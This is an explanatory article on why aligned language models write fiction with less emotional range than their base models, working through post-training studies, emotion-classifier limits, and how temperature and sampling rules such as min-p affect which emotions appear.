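# Restoring emotional diversity in the outputs of aligned language models

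## Emotional range before and after alignment training

The emotional diversity of a language model's output is the spread of emotions across many answers to one prompt and within a single long answer. Assistants such as chatbots tend to have less of it than the base models they are trained from. Their fiction has fewer quarrels and surprises and more even-toned narration, and their opinions lean favourable. Of the remedies researchers have proposed, the easiest change how a finished model picks its words or what the prompt asks for. Others change the training or blend the assistant with its base model. Each remedy depends on an assumption about what happened to the missing emotions, so this section begins with what is lost and how much.

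### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, which usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then makes it more likely to give answers that people prefer, or that a reward model used in place of human judges scores highly. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives a reward for good ones. When a program can check the answers,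 as in arithmetic, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model that results from post-training is the aligned model.

Language models generate text the same way before and after alignment training. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities before the draw, and one below 1 sharpens them. Nucleus sampling (or top-p) draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%. Because the draw is random, one prompt has many possible answers, each with its own probability. Ten samples are often too few to show whether angry answers are rare or absent.

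### Four things that a remedy might change

Psychologists commonly describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm they are). Anger and joy are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while sadness is unpleasant and fairly low in arousal. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) measured how well an emotion label predicts the valence of a tweet, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect separation). Joy scored 0.879 and sadness 0.679, but surprise scored only 0.076. Expressing less surprise therefore does not make a model's output more positive or more negative.

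Valence and arousal can also change separately in generated fiction. *SENSE* (2026) describes a system that writes visual novels along planned emotional tracks. In its output, 23.6% of sentences had marked valence, compared with 15.3% for a plain baseline. The share with marked arousal was slightly lower than the baseline's, at 85.0% compared with 86.9%.

A passage shows mixed emotion when it expresses positive and negative feelings at the same time. *EmoBench* (2024), a test of emotional understanding, includes a simple example in which two friends enter the same competition, one wins, and the other is proud of her but disappointed for himself. If he felt disappointed first and proud later, that would be a change of feeling rather than mixed emotion.

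Suppose a model writes ten letters from a daughter who is leaving home. A remedy could shift their average valence, making the letters sadder or happier. A preference for positive text in the training data would be one reason for a high starting average. The remedy could also widen the spread among the letters, so that one is furious and another relieved. It could raise the intensity, turning mild regret into anguish in every letter. Studies that request a given intensity summarise the result as gain, the slope of achieved against requested intensity. Or it could add movement within a single text, so that a letter begins angry and ends tender.

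These four measures can easily diverge. Ten letters that all pass from anger to tenderness have plenty of movement within each letter but no spread across the set. Five ecstatic letters and five desperate ones can have the same average valence as ten bland ones. A result about one measure is therefore not evidence about the others, and much of the literature reports only one.

For spread, the usual measure is Shannon entropy, and its exponential is easier to read:

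N_eff = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in category i, and N_eff, the effective number of categories, is the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to emotion ratings. Six language models played people from the United States, Mexico or Chile and rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express each of twelve emotions in four everyday situations, with 190 samples per prompt. European American participants in the original human study effectively used 4.94 of the six points on the scale, while the models in that role used 2.79 on average. The study measured ratings on a form, not emotion in prose.

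How answers are sorted into categories matters more than the formula for N_eff. For example, two batches of ten one-word answers might describe how a character feels on her last day at work. In the first batch, "happy" appears eight times, and "calm" and "sad" appear once each, so N_eff counted by word is 1.9. The second batch replaces the eight uses of "happy" with "happy", "glad", "joyful", "cheerful", "delighted", "pleased", "thrilled" and "elated". All ten words are now different, so N_eff counted by word rises to 10. Counted by emotion, it is still 1.9, because eight answers still express joy, one calm and one sadness.

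In real corpora, whether human or machine text is more diverse also depends on what is measured, as three comparisons show, though none of them measured emotion. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) found that machine texts had more varied vocabulary than human ones, scoring 43.0 against 38.5 on a measure of distinct words within a moving window. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human and 800 machine essays on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between two essays was practically equal (0.825 for people, 0.824 for models), but the distance in style was almost four times as large among the human essays. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that human news articles had more varied grammar than those of any model, but most of the models had more varied vocabulary than the human writers.

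### What happened to three collections of stories

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured emotion at every stage of post-training. They began with three collections of human fiction: 3,023 short stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019; the 230 stories of Tell Me a Story, which 28 recruited writers wrote from prompts in a series of workshops; and 100 stories from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site without editors. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and had a language model write the rest, five times for each cut. The human reference for each machine continuation is the original author's ending, starting from the same sentence.

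The models were four checkpoints of OLMo 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. All four have the same architecture, size and pretraining. The researchers sampled text from each at temperature 1.2 and top-p 0.95. A classifier gave each sentence one of the 28 labels in GoEmotions, a widely used dataset of Reddit comments labeled by emotion, and the researchers grouped the labels into families. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. "Surprise and curiosity" also includes confusion and realization.

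For the *New Yorker* stories the shares of sentences, in per cent, came out as follows.

| Family | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
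| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Conflict rises from about 20% in the human authors' endings to about 47% in the base model's, then falls to about 7.5% in the final model's. Surprise and curiosity follow the same pattern, at 21% in the human endings, 33% in the base model's and 13% in the final model's. Neutral prose does the opposite, falling from 29% in the human endings to 13% in the base model's, then rising to 45% in the final model's. Most of the fall in conflict happens during SFT, and most of the fall in surprise happens during DPO. RLVR changes little.

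Sadness, fear and warmth, in the lower half of the table, stay fairly stable after SFT, and sadness and fear end slightly above the human level. Post-training removed anger and related emotions, along with surprise, but not negative emotion in general. Warmth ends slightly below the human share, so the usual complaint that assistants are relentlessly cheerful doesn't describe this model's fiction. The base model has hardly any sadness (2.0%), so returning to it would be a poor way to get more sadness.

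Calculated from the same table, the effective number of families is 6.0 for the human endings, 3.6 for the base model and 5.2 for the final, aligned model. By this measure, the final model has a wider emotional mix than the base model, because nearly half of the base model's sentences fall into a single family. When neutral sentences are excluded, the final model has 5.8 effective families out of six, compared with 5.3 for the human authors. Its emotional sentences are spread very evenly over the families, but there are fewer of them, and too few are angry.

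These shares are averages over thousands of continuations, so they do not show how emotion varies from one ending to another. A conflict share of 20% could mean that a fifth of every ending is conflict, or that one ending in five is entirely conflict and the rest have none. The study compares the five continuations of the same opening on style, where variance fell to 0.43 of the base model's by the final stage, but it does not report how much they differ in emotion. Its other two measures do not cover emotion either. The unevenness of the jumps in topic from sentence to sentence, a measure of movement in meaning, dropped by 22% relative to the human endings. The variance in style across stories fell from six times the human level in the base model to about half the human level in the final one.

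### Overshoot, and overshoot past what

Li and colleagues conclude that post-training over-corrects, moving each of the three main shares past the human level and leaving it further away than in the base model. The over-correction does appear in the *New Yorker* stories, but by the study's own figures only neutral prose ends up further from human writing. Its distance grows slightly, from 15.5 points in the base model to 16.4 in the final model. The conflict share goes from 26.7 points too high to 12.3 points too low, and the distance for surprise and curiosity falls from 11.5 points to 8.0.

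The other two collections show yet another pattern. The table shows how many percentage points each share is above or below the human reference, first for the base model and then for the final model.

| Collection | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | +26.7 / −12.3 | +11.5 / −8.0 | −15.5 / +16.4 |
| Tell Me a Story | +1.0 / −5.3 | +17.5 / −1.6 | −7.4 / +4.0 |
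| StoryStar | −0.2 / −4.7 | +10.4 / −1.2 | −4.3 / +0.2 |

In amateur and workshop fiction, the base model produces about as much conflict as human writers do, and post-training roughly halves it, so the claim of a growing distance from human writing is right there. A lack of conflict is also the only deficit that appears everywhere. Post-training brings surprise and neutral prose closer to human levels, and on StoryStar the final model's share of neutral sentences matches the human share almost exactly.

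The point matters somewhat to the study's argument. The researchers consider whether post-training merely tones down an overwrought draft, as a good editor would. They reject this reading because the final model ends further from human affect than the base model was, and because it departs most from *The New Yorker*, the collection with the most professional editing. The first reason does not hold for two of the three model families in that collection, but the second still does.

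Some of the base model's excess conflict and surprise may be an artefact of run-on text generated at a high temperature. In the *New Yorker* runs, its continuations average 498 words in 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, against 16 in the human endings. Each sentence gets one label regardless of length, so a longer sentence has more room for emotionally charged content. In the other two collections, the base model's sentences are shorter, at roughly 29 and 23 words, and its excess of conflict and surprise is correspondingly smaller. Three collections are too few to prove this explanation, but the pattern is consistent with it. The researchers suggest another explanation, that web text over-represents emotionally marked genres, but they did not test it.

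The base model was also prompted differently from the three later checkpoints. It received only the story, while they received an instruction to continue it. To test the instruction's effect, Li and colleagues put it in front of the story as plain text and ran the base model again. Conflict and surprise together dropped from 79.0% to 68.9% on *The New Yorker* and scarcely changed on the other two collections, so the wording of the prompt explains only a small part of the change. Prompting differences affect any comparison of models before and after alignment to some extent. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how models describe abstract concepts, obtained usable lists from base models only by showing them worked examples first. When the researchers chose examples that favoured one category, the base models' answers shifted towards that category by 6 to 8 percentage points, about twice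 as much as those of the instruction-tuned versions.

The strongest qualification comes from other model families. For Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the study compares only the base model with the finished assistant and reports conflict and surprise as one combined share. That share falls in all nine combinations of model and collection, so the direction of change looks general. On *The New Yorker*, it ends close to the human figure for all three models. Qwen falls from 67.6% to 38.9% (human 41.0%), Llama ends at 35.3% (human 37.2%) and Gemma at 32.8% (human 33.1%). In the other six combinations, the assistants still write more conflict and surprise than the human authors, in Llama's case more than twice as much. On this evidence, the drop to half the human level is specific to OLMo. The combined figure may hide a shortage of conflict behind a surplus of surprise, but the published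 shares for these three families do not separate the two.

### The human reference as the target

OLMo's base model also departs from the human mix of emotions, so a remedy should not aim simply to undo post-training. Returning OLMo to its base model would give a *New Yorker* story more than twice the human share of conflict and less than a quarter of the human level of sadness and warmth. Maximum spread is no better as a goal. An even split would give each of the seven families 14%, which is too much fear and warmth for *The New Yorker*, and too little conflict for *The New Yorker* but too much for StoryStar.

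The human reference is the distribution of emotions in human writing for the same task. The task matters because this distribution varies between kinds of fiction. In the human endings, conflict and surprise together take up 41.0% of sentences in *The New Yorker*, 26.5% in Tell Me a Story and 23.2% on StoryStar. In the final OLMo model's endings, the figures are 20.7%, 19.5% and 17.3%. The gap between collections has shrunk from nearly 18 points to about 3, so the model writes much the same emotional mix whatever story it has to finish. Adding a fixed amount of conflict to every story would not restore that variation. It would bring the endings for one collection closer to the human level but could push those for another above it.

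More varied outputs can even match human responses less closely. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues raised the temperature, Qwen 3 used clearly more of the rating scale, but its score for agreement with the human patterns fell from 4 to 1 on a scale from −9 to 9. Any measure of diversity should therefore be reported with a measure of distance from the human distribution. One distance they use is the Wasserstein distance, which adds up how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. It suits ratings from 1 to 6, but emotion families have no natural order, so one has to compare their shares directly, as above, or first decide how far anger is from fear.

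A human reference is not a standard of quality. *The New Yorker* is a single magazine with its own taste, and Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether they found the flatter endings worse.

### The limits of one label per sentence

All the shares above come from a rough classifier. The researchers took a model trained on Reddit comments and adapted it to fiction with 12,000 sentences from literary prose, labeled by another language model, GPT-5.5. Human annotators checked 1,000 of these sentences and agreed with GPT-5.5 on emotion families at a kappa of 0.68 (kappa is agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). That is respectable for emotion, since *HUME* (2025) reports human agreement of only 0.39 on one common emotion dataset, partly because texts held several feelings at once.

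On held-out sentences, the classifier finds about half of those GPT-5.5 marked as conflict and about half of those it marked as surprise or curiosity. When choosing among all 28 labels, it picks the right one 53% of the time. It is nearly useless for rare emotions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, is 0.18 for pride, 0.14 for nervousness, 0.09 for caring and 0 for grief, which had four examples in the test set. If a remedy restored grief to a model's stories, this classifier would very probably miss it.

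That weakens the reassuring half of the result more than the alarming half. Conflict, surprise and neutral prose each have a validation score, but validation groups sadness, fear and warmth into one residual class. GPT-5.5 also gave a different label to about half of the sentences labeled "sadness". Sadness may well stay stable, but that finding relies on the least tested part of the instrument.

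Li and colleagues argue that classifier errors can hide flattening but not create it, because the same classifier reads human and machine text and its mistakes should make the two look more alike. In their simulation, a true gap of about 20 points appears as one of 10. They also recomputed the shares from the classifier's probabilities instead of its top choice, and the final model still had far less conflict and surprise than the human authors (24.2% against 41.1%). The argument is sound if the error rates are the same for both kinds of text, but nobody measured them on machine text, since the 12,000 sentences include none of the continuations from the experiment. The rates may differ because, as *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out, GoEmotions and similar collections mark emotion with explicit words. A classifier trained on such data may do well on "she was furious" and badly on a woman who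 puts down her fork and leaves the room. If aligned models name feelings where literary authors imply them, the classifier undercounts emotion in the human endings and the real gap is larger than measured. If the models imply feelings where the authors name them, the real gap is smaller.

Mixed emotion is a harder problem because allowing only one label per sentence excludes it. A sentence about a father who is both proud and heartbroken at his daughter's wedding would be labeled pride, sadness, or quite possibly neutral. Öhman and Mohammad looked for mixed emotion in the raw GoEmotions judgments, before annotators' labels were merged. Among the 35,994 judgments with more than one emotion label, 16.3% combined a positive emotion with a negative one. That is 3.8% of all emotional judgments, rising from 1.1% for the shortest comments to 6.0% for the longest, so mixed emotion should be more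 common in a long story than in a Reddit comment. After the usual clean-up, which keeps a label only when two annotators chose it, 2.7% of comments have both positive and negative labels.

Averaging valence can make mixed emotion look like no emotion, because feelings such as joy and sadness have opposite valence. Among the tweets that Öhman and Mohammad examined, those with opposed labels were rated "neutral or mixed" in valence more than twice as often as the others (38.2% against 16.4%), and that rating does not separate neutral tweets from mixed ones. If the share of "neutral" text grew on such a scale, some of the growth could therefore be bittersweet text, and the scale would not show it.

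In a separate experiment, the same researchers used a measure that distinguishes flat text from text with opposed feelings. Annotators placed one or more points on a wheel, where the direction from the centre represents the emotion and the distance represents its strength. Intensity is the average distance of the points from the centre. Coherence is the distance of their midpoint from the centre, divided by the intensity. Two points at strength 0.8 on opposite sides of the wheel average to the centre, as if the text were flat, but their intensity is 0.8 and their coherence is 0. High intensity with low coherence therefore indicates opposed feelings, while a flat sentence would have an intensity near 0.

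The experiment also suggests that mixed emotion should be measured in passages longer than a single word. Annotators judged 23.2% of isolated words to be both positive and negative, but only 8.9% of the same words within a sentence, because the sentence usually made clear which was meant. Counting ambivalent words in a story would therefore overstate its mixed emotion.

That work concerns human annotations of words. In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) try to measure "affective complexity" in whole stories, defining it as the presence of several, contradictory or changing emotions. They have a language model score 100 short stories: 50 from the literary canon, 30 from pulp magazines and 20 by language models. Their example of high complexity is Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", in which a conversation between two people involves love, coercion, resentment and grief, though they name none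 of them. A sentence classifier would presumably label most of that dialogue neutral.

The machine-written stories scored lowest on emotional representation, which includes affective complexity as one of its four parts, though the gap was smaller than for cultural or philosophical depth. But the scores hardly changed when the judging model received only a title and an author's name instead of the story, so its scores for Kafka or Hemingway may reflect reputations learned in training. The definition of affective complexity also combines contradictory feelings and changing feelings in one score, so a story that goes from sad to happy can score higher without any bittersweet passages. The 20 machine stories also do not pair base models with their aligned versions, which is the comparison needed to measure the effect of alignment training.

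A first attempt at that comparison could use existing data. Li and colleagues stored the classifier's probabilities for all 28 labels for every sentence in their study, but used them only to recompute the family shares. With these probabilities, researchers could count the passages in which a positive and a negative label both score high, at each of the four checkpoints and in the human endings, without generating new text. The classifier would still be unreliable on rare emotions, but joy and sadness, which it handles better, would be enough for a start.

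## Why some emotions become rare

An emotion can become rare in a model's answers in at least three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. The first is sharpening, where post-training makes likely answers even likelier, whatever they express. Sharpening makes furious letters rarer only because they were already uncommon, so flattening the probabilities should bring them back. The second is a tilt, where post-training favours one kind of answer, such as cheerful ones, over others that were just as likely. Flattening weakens a tilt without removing it, so a remedy has to counteract it through the prompt or a different reward. The third is that the model produces an emotion so rarely that no examples of it come up in further training, and then someone has to find or write them.

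### Sharpening through a taste for the typical

The best-developed account of sharpening starts with the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters bring this taste to their judgments and that reward models learn it from them. (The title refers to their remedy, a prompt that asks for several answers with probabilities.) Leaving out a noise term that later cancels, they write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

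r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the whole answer under the base model, used as a proxy for how typical the text is. The weight α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and r_true covers everything else they value.

Preference tuning does not simply maximise this reward. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, here the base model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. A standard result gives the model that does best under this objective:

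π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Since exp(α log π_ref/β) equals π_ref raised to the power α/β, inserting the reward gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1. If one of two equally good answers is ten times as likely as the other in the base model, γ = 2 makes it a hundred times as likely. A request for a story has many equally good answers, so their relative likelihood depends on how typical they are. The first factor does not depend directly on emotion, so it makes an angry answer rarer only if that answer is less typical.

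To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, and a difference of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of the higher rating by 42% to 47%. The estimates were slightly smaller, 0.46 and 0.49, when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness. In four more preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs. One of the four, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by GPT-4, so the preference is not limited to human raters.

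This is good evidence for the sign of α and much weaker evidence for its size. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may well be both more helpful and more typical. The units also don't match, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens, while the regression used the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, the estimate of 0.57 therefore corresponds to an α of about 0.003. With β = 0.1, a common choice in DPO, γ is 1.03, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give 6.7. γ reaches 2 only for answers of about six tokens or fewer. Raters may really prefer typical text, but too weakly for this mechanism to explain much of the lost variety in a story.

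The derivation also assumes that training reaches its optimum and that the reference model is the base model, but preference tuning usually starts from the SFT checkpoint, so it further favors whatever SFT has already made likely. The test also measured how typical the wording was, not what emotion it expressed.

Answers can become less varied without any such taste. If α is 0, the formula still multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by exp(difference in reward/β). With a weak penalty of β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 becomes a factor of about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, so a good answer that was rare stays rare. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that common settings with a weak penalty or equal rewards tend to specify a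 target with a single peak, so even perfect training would produce little variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. Both papers concern variety in general, and neither implies that anger should disappear before sadness.

### What a higher temperature could undo

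Suppose that temperature acted on whole answers, raising the probability of each to the power 1/T and then rescaling. The trained model would become

π_T(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(γ/T) · exp(r_true(x, y)/(βT))

At T = γ, the exponent of the base probability returns to 1, which removes the sharpening. Because βγ = α + β, the second factor becomes exp(r_true/(α + β)), which still tilts the distribution, but less than before.

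In an invented example, a base model writes farewell letters, of which 50% are positive, 30% mixed and 20% negative. Each group counts as a single answer. Training sharpens this distribution with γ = 2 and also favours positive letters by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. Squaring the shares gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Multiplying the first by 7.4 and rescaling so that the shares sum to 1 gives the fourth row below.

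| Letters, in per cent (rounded) | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Sharpening alone | 66 | 24 | 11 |
| Tilt alone | 88 | 7 | 5 |
| Sharpening and tilt | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| Sharpening and tilt, at T = 2 | 73 | 16 | 11 |

If sharpening were the only change, a temperature of 2 would fully reverse it. Because of the tilt, negative letters would still have only about half their original share. A temperature of about 5 would bring positive letters back to 50%, but it would also lower the exponent on the base probability to 0.4. A garbled letter that the base model made a thousand times less likely than a sensible one would then be only 16 times less likely, before counting any difference in reward.

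The ratio of mixed to negative letters in the table also distinguishes the two processes. Sharpening raises it from 1.5 to 2.25, while a tilt towards positive letters leaves it at 1.5 because the tilt scales both groups by the same factor.

All this is an idealization, because temperature is actually applied one token at a time. Suppose half of a model's letters are the same cheerful letter, beginning "Dear", and the other half are split equally among 50 different angry letters, all beginning "Mother". Applying T = 2 to whole letters would reduce the cheerful letter's share to 12%. Applying it to each token leaves the first word evenly split between "Dear" and "Mother", so the cheerful letter's share stays at 50%.

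### Do raters prefer positive answers?

Language models' tilt towards positive text may come from preference data. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) found that chatroom conversations simulated with eight language models were more positive than human ones and contained fewer words of disagreement. They then measured sentiment in two preference datasets, PRISM (about 137,000 scored answers) and UltraFeedback (about 512,000). In both, preferred answers were more positive on average than rejected ones, and the gap was larger in PRISM.

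"Preferred" here means that an answer scored above the midpoint of the scale, not that it beat another answer to the same prompt. Part of the gap could therefore come from the prompts. A question about holiday plans may draw cheerful answers that are easy to rate highly, while a question about a bereavement may draw sad answers that are harder to rate highly. With this many answers, even a trivial gap would be statistically significant. Bian and colleagues describe the link to model behaviour as correlational.

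*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) suggests that the emotional gap between chosen and rejected answers is small. In its data, chosen answers contained slightly more joy and love and rejected ones slightly more anger, but sentiment barely helped to predict which answer won.

A small preference can produce a large tilt because training divides the reward by β. Suppose that raters pick the more positive of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn choices into rewards, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, the model that maximises the objective multiplies the odds of a positive answer by exp(2), as in the example above. This would raise the share of positive letters from 50% to 88%, although actual training may stop well short of that optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process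 for another bias. When raters on average favour answers that agree with the user, the learned reward favours agreement and training can amplify it.

Reward models themselves offer more direct evidence. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared ten reward models' scores for single tokens with the tokens' ratings in two sentiment dictionaries. Positive words scored higher. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. But the prompt was a request for the "greatest thing ever", so positive words were better answers. Repeating the test with a request for the saddest thing ever would show whether the models reward positivity or just relevance.

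### How a few stories can set the default

A tilt can arise without a broad preference across the whole dataset. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by asking four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story without further instructions. Much of the sameness came from 11 names, jobs and places, at least one of which appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Over half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had someone called Elias, a name roughly 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels.

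The researchers then searched the public training data of OLMo 3. The 11 words were rare in its pretraining text. Of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data, only 3.8% contained any of them. The share rose with each stage, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. At least one of the words appeared in 20.4% of the 1,650 stories from one source of instruction-following examples, but in only 2.6% of the 59,276 stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

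A preference for text typical of the base model does not easily explain why lighthouse keepers appear so often. If they were rare in pretraining, such a preference should make them rarer still, because it raises their probability to a power above 1. The base model might give them a high probability after the specific words "write a story", but Hamilton and Mimno did not test that. It seems more likely that a small part of the post-training data made these stories a default, which later training then reinforced. This is unproven, since nobody retrained the model without them. For pairs of answers, the researchers also counted only the accepted one, so their figures do not show whether lighthouse stories were preferred to the alternatives.

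They guess that training favours the safest stories because many others in the data contain adult content or copyrighted characters. Such a preference could plausibly remove quarrels too, but the study counted names, jobs and places and did not measure emotion.

### Emotions that almost never appear

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best model under a KL penalty, as in the formulas above, gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce. But that probability can be too small to matter. If raters choose the calmer of two answers 60% of the time and β is 0.05, the share of angry answers falls from 20% to about 1 in 13,000 at the optimum. The chance of finding at least one among 16 samples is then about 1 in 800.

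The rarity of an emotion matters for any training method that samples answers and rewards the best of them. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, found that sampled candidates stayed close to neutral even when the prompt requested extreme emotion, so preference training had nothing extreme to reward. The models they sampled from had already been instruction-tuned, so an earlier sharpening or tilt may have caused the rarity. Whatever the cause, a new reward does little good until something produces the missing answers.

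### Which explanation fits the loss of conflict and surprise

Li and colleagues measured the share of each emotion in OLMo's fiction at each training stage, which allows a rough test. In all three collections, the base model wrote about conflict at least as often as people did, so conflict was not already rare at that stage.

Sharpening alone could reduce conflict if conflict can take more forms than calm narration. Sharpening acts on individual answers, and an emotion can be common while each way of expressing it is rare. Suppose that a story has 60 possible angry endings with a probability of 1% each and 10 neutral ones with 4% each. With γ = 2, the angry share drops from 60% to 27%, although nothing in the training disfavours anger. Applying the same calculation to the total share of each emotion does not reproduce the observed change. Squaring the base model's *New Yorker* shares and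 rescaling them would give 64% conflict and 5% neutral prose, whereas the final model has about 8% and 45%. Li and colleagues did not measure how many forms each emotion took, so it remains unclear whether sharpening explains the drop in conflict.

The step from SFT to DPO gives the cleanest comparison because both checkpoints received the same instruction. In the *New Yorker* continuations, the share of surprise and curiosity fell by almost half and that of conflict by a fifth, while the other five families, including neutral prose, each grew by 19% to 27%. A tilt against surprise and conflict would produce this pattern, with the other families expanding to fill the gap. Sharpening the distribution over families would instead have widened the existing differences, but surprise went from 2.9 times as common as sadness after SFT to only 1.2 times after DPO.

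A tilt towards positive emotion does not explain these numbers either. Warmth grew by 27% and sadness by 22%, a negligible difference given how poorly the classifier separates the quieter emotions. Öhman and Mohammad's tweets showed that surprise carries almost no information about valence, so a preference for pleasant text would not explain its loss. The data look more like a preference for smooth, undisturbed narration. Li and colleagues list raters' liking for conventional continuations among several possible causes that they could not separate. The positivity that Bian and colleagues found may matter more for opinions and conversation than for fiction.

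The timing of the loss is also hard to explain by preferences. Of the 39 percentage points of conflict that disappeared from the *New Yorker* continuations, 36 had gone by the end of SFT, before the model saw any preference pairs. The change of prompt accounts for some of this, since the base model wrote less conflict and more surprise when it received the instruction. In Tell Me a Story, too, most of the fall in both families came during SFT. On StoryStar, conflict fell mainly during DPO, from 8.4% to 5.8%. SFT teaches a model to imitate example answers, and if those are mostly explanations and instructions, their even tone may carry over into stories. Li and colleagues raise this possibility but did not inspect the examples. Correcting only the preference data would not address the loss that occurs during SFT.

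Style lost most of its variety during preference tuning, after most of the conflict had already gone. Among the five continuations of the same *New Yorker* opening, the variance in style was still 83% of the base model's after SFT, then dropped to 37% after DPO. Theories of sharpening also place the narrowing at this stage. A remedy that only flattens probabilities should therefore restore varied style more readily than conflict, which was scarce in the final model's outputs even at a temperature of 1.2.

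## Raising the temperature and changing the sampling rule

The easiest remedy is to change how words are sampled, without changing the model or the prompt. It relies on the missing emotions still having a usable probability, but being picked too rarely by ordinary sampling. This is a reasonable assumption if alignment has sharpened the model's distribution, but not if it has tilted the distribution toward certain emotions.

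### Three sampling rules on one sentence

Suppose a model is continuing a story from the words "When he read her letter, he felt". It gives "relieved" a probability of 60%, "happy" 25%, "sad" 8% and "angry" 4%. Another 300 words, nearly all of them nonsense here, share the remaining 3%, at 0.01% each.

At a temperature (T) of 2, the software takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. "Relieved" goes from 15 times as likely as "angry" to about 4 times as likely. But "angry" goes from 400 times as likely as any one of the 300 nonsense words to only 20 times as likely. The nonsense words' combined share rises from 3% to 63%, while the share of "angry" barely changes.

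Top-p and min-p remove unlikely words before sampling. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches 90%. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p for high temperatures. Min-p sets the cutoff relative to the most likely word, so at 0.1 it keeps only words at least a tenth as likely as that one. In the table, the temperature is applied before the cutoff.

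| Next word, in per cent | T = 1 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 2 | T = 2, top-p 0.9 | T = 2, min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relieved | 60.0 | 64.5 | 16.3 | 18.1 | 44.1 |
| happy | 25.0 | 26.9 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 28.5 |
| sad | 8.0 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 16.1 |
| angry | 4.0 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| 300 rare words | 3.0 | 0 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 0 |

At the ordinary temperature, top-p removes anger. At T = 2, it includes 253 of the rare words because the total probability doesn't reach 90% without them. Min-p works much better at T = 2. Its cutoff of 1.6% keeps all four sensible words and removes the rest, and the probability of anger nearly triples.

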